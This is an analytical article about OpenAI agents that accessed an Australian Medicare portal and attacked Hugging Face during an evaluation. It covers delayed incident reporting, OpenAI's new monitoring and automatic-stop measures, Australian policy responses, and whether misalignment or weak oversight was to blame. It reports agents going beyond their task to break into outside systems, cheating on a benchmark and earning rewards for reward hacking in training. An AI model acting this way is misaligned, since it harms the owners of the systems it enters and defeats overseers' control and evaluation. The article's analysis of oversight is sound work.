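OpenAI had the agent's records and Services Australia had the portal, so either could have noticed this in June, but neither did. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. This asynchronous oversight worked, but almost two months late.

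At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

The 84-day figure counts from 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Based on the times in the released documents, the delay was just under 83 days. OpenAI documented the incident after about 54 days and first told someone in Australia another 29 days later.

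The 54 days were a delay in detection, but during the other 29, OpenAI knew about the incident and could have reported it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted more facts first and had since learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

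By September, Services Australia could fix the weakness, and OpenAI could delete what its agent had copied. But for 84 days, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so this was a real risk. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, home affairs minister Tony Burke said attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, down from about two and a half years.

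OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users hadn't intended. In October it was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for more such incidents. The search used around 7,000 processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day.

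### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change is to monitor far more of what its agents do. Software now examines agents' reasoning and sequences of actions during training, testing and employees' coding work, and the company aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. It examines sequences because reading a file, finding a password and logging in may each look harmless alone. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. This should give overseers the epistemic access they lacked in July.

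OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence than catching a new incident in time would be. More alerts wouldn't have been enough, because people who received the alert on 27 June traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

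A second change deals with that problem. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In signal detection terms, this lowers the amount of evidence needed to stop a test but doesn't make staff any better at recognising danger. It also leads to more needless pauses, which a company can tolerate more easily in a test than in a product that customers are using.

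OpenAI is also building tools that can halt a whole class of tests at once, and others that would end a test if nobody answers an alert. Both give overseers more causal power. The automatic stop would also guard against a failure of self-control, in which the person on call sees the alert but doesn't act. New rules will specify which signs staff must escalate and who may decide to stop or restart a test. These rules address the gap in early July, when the people who knew about the message board weren't in charge of the response.

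Halting the research model's training on 25 July was a cruder use of causal power. It prevented further harm from that model and gave people time to study the records. But people still have to work out what to look for during a pause, and its value depends on what they learn before they restart. When OpenAI's two-day pause in early July ended, the server had been repaired but the agents were the same.

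Outside evaluators could help with the remaining condition, fitting intentions. A company's own staff may want to finish a test that its next product depends on, while an outsider has less reason to let it run. But OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike after the attack, to investigate it. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced how it handled edits and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

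In late July, shortly before its own investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. An investigator whose access depends on the company's goodwill is still in a weak position, and nothing in the August reports gives outsiders the power to stop a test.

### What Australia may require

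None of these changes requires OpenAI to tell a victim promptly. On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned after the Medicare incident. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings.

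EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, although some headlines described a new duty to report. The Australian government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and it is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had opened no investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

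A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI spent gathering facts, but it would not have directly affected the 54 days before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A deadline could also discourage a company from looking closely, unless the law requires it to monitor its agents. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would make them less likely to avoid looking.

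### Misaligned agents or absent overseers

One reading of these events is that the agents were misaligned and better oversight would only have limited the damage. The evidence of misalignment is strong. The agents were instructed to exploit one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found that they also recognised it as unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

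The transcripts contradict the idea that the agents didn't know they were doing something wrong. In earlier, more forgiving coverage, Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was probably right about the motive, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

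The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An aligned agent given an impossible task would report that it couldn't do it. The Medicare agent behaved much like these agents on a quite different assignment, which suggests that the agents' general tendencies were at fault, and not only one badly designed test.

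IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead treats the absence of oversight as the main fault, and the record of ignored warnings supports this reading. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, or hadn't restarted it on 7 July, those agents wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with the instructions and software of the company's ordinary products. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript the company tested.

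But stopping the test would not have changed the model. An agent that behaves well only under particular instructions will cause trouble again when someone omits those instructions, as OpenAI deliberately does when it tests for dangerous abilities. Stopping the test on 27 June also would not have prevented the Medicare breach, which had happened more than a week earlier. The first reading better explains the events of June and July. The agents attacked because they were misaligned, and poor oversight let them get so far.

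It is less convincing about the months before, because people could also have been overseeing the training. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that models had earned rewards for cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and was rewarded for a perfect answer. Cheating of this kind and probing of the surrounding computer systems both became more common as training went on. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission.

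A person who had noticed this in May could have stopped a few agents and also had the rewards corrected before later versions of the model learned from them. In this case, the lack of human oversight probably made the model worse and its failures more harmful. The evidence comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own training, which METR didn't examine. OpenAI also says it had already fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed and that some still slip through, so a reviewer in May might have missed these too.
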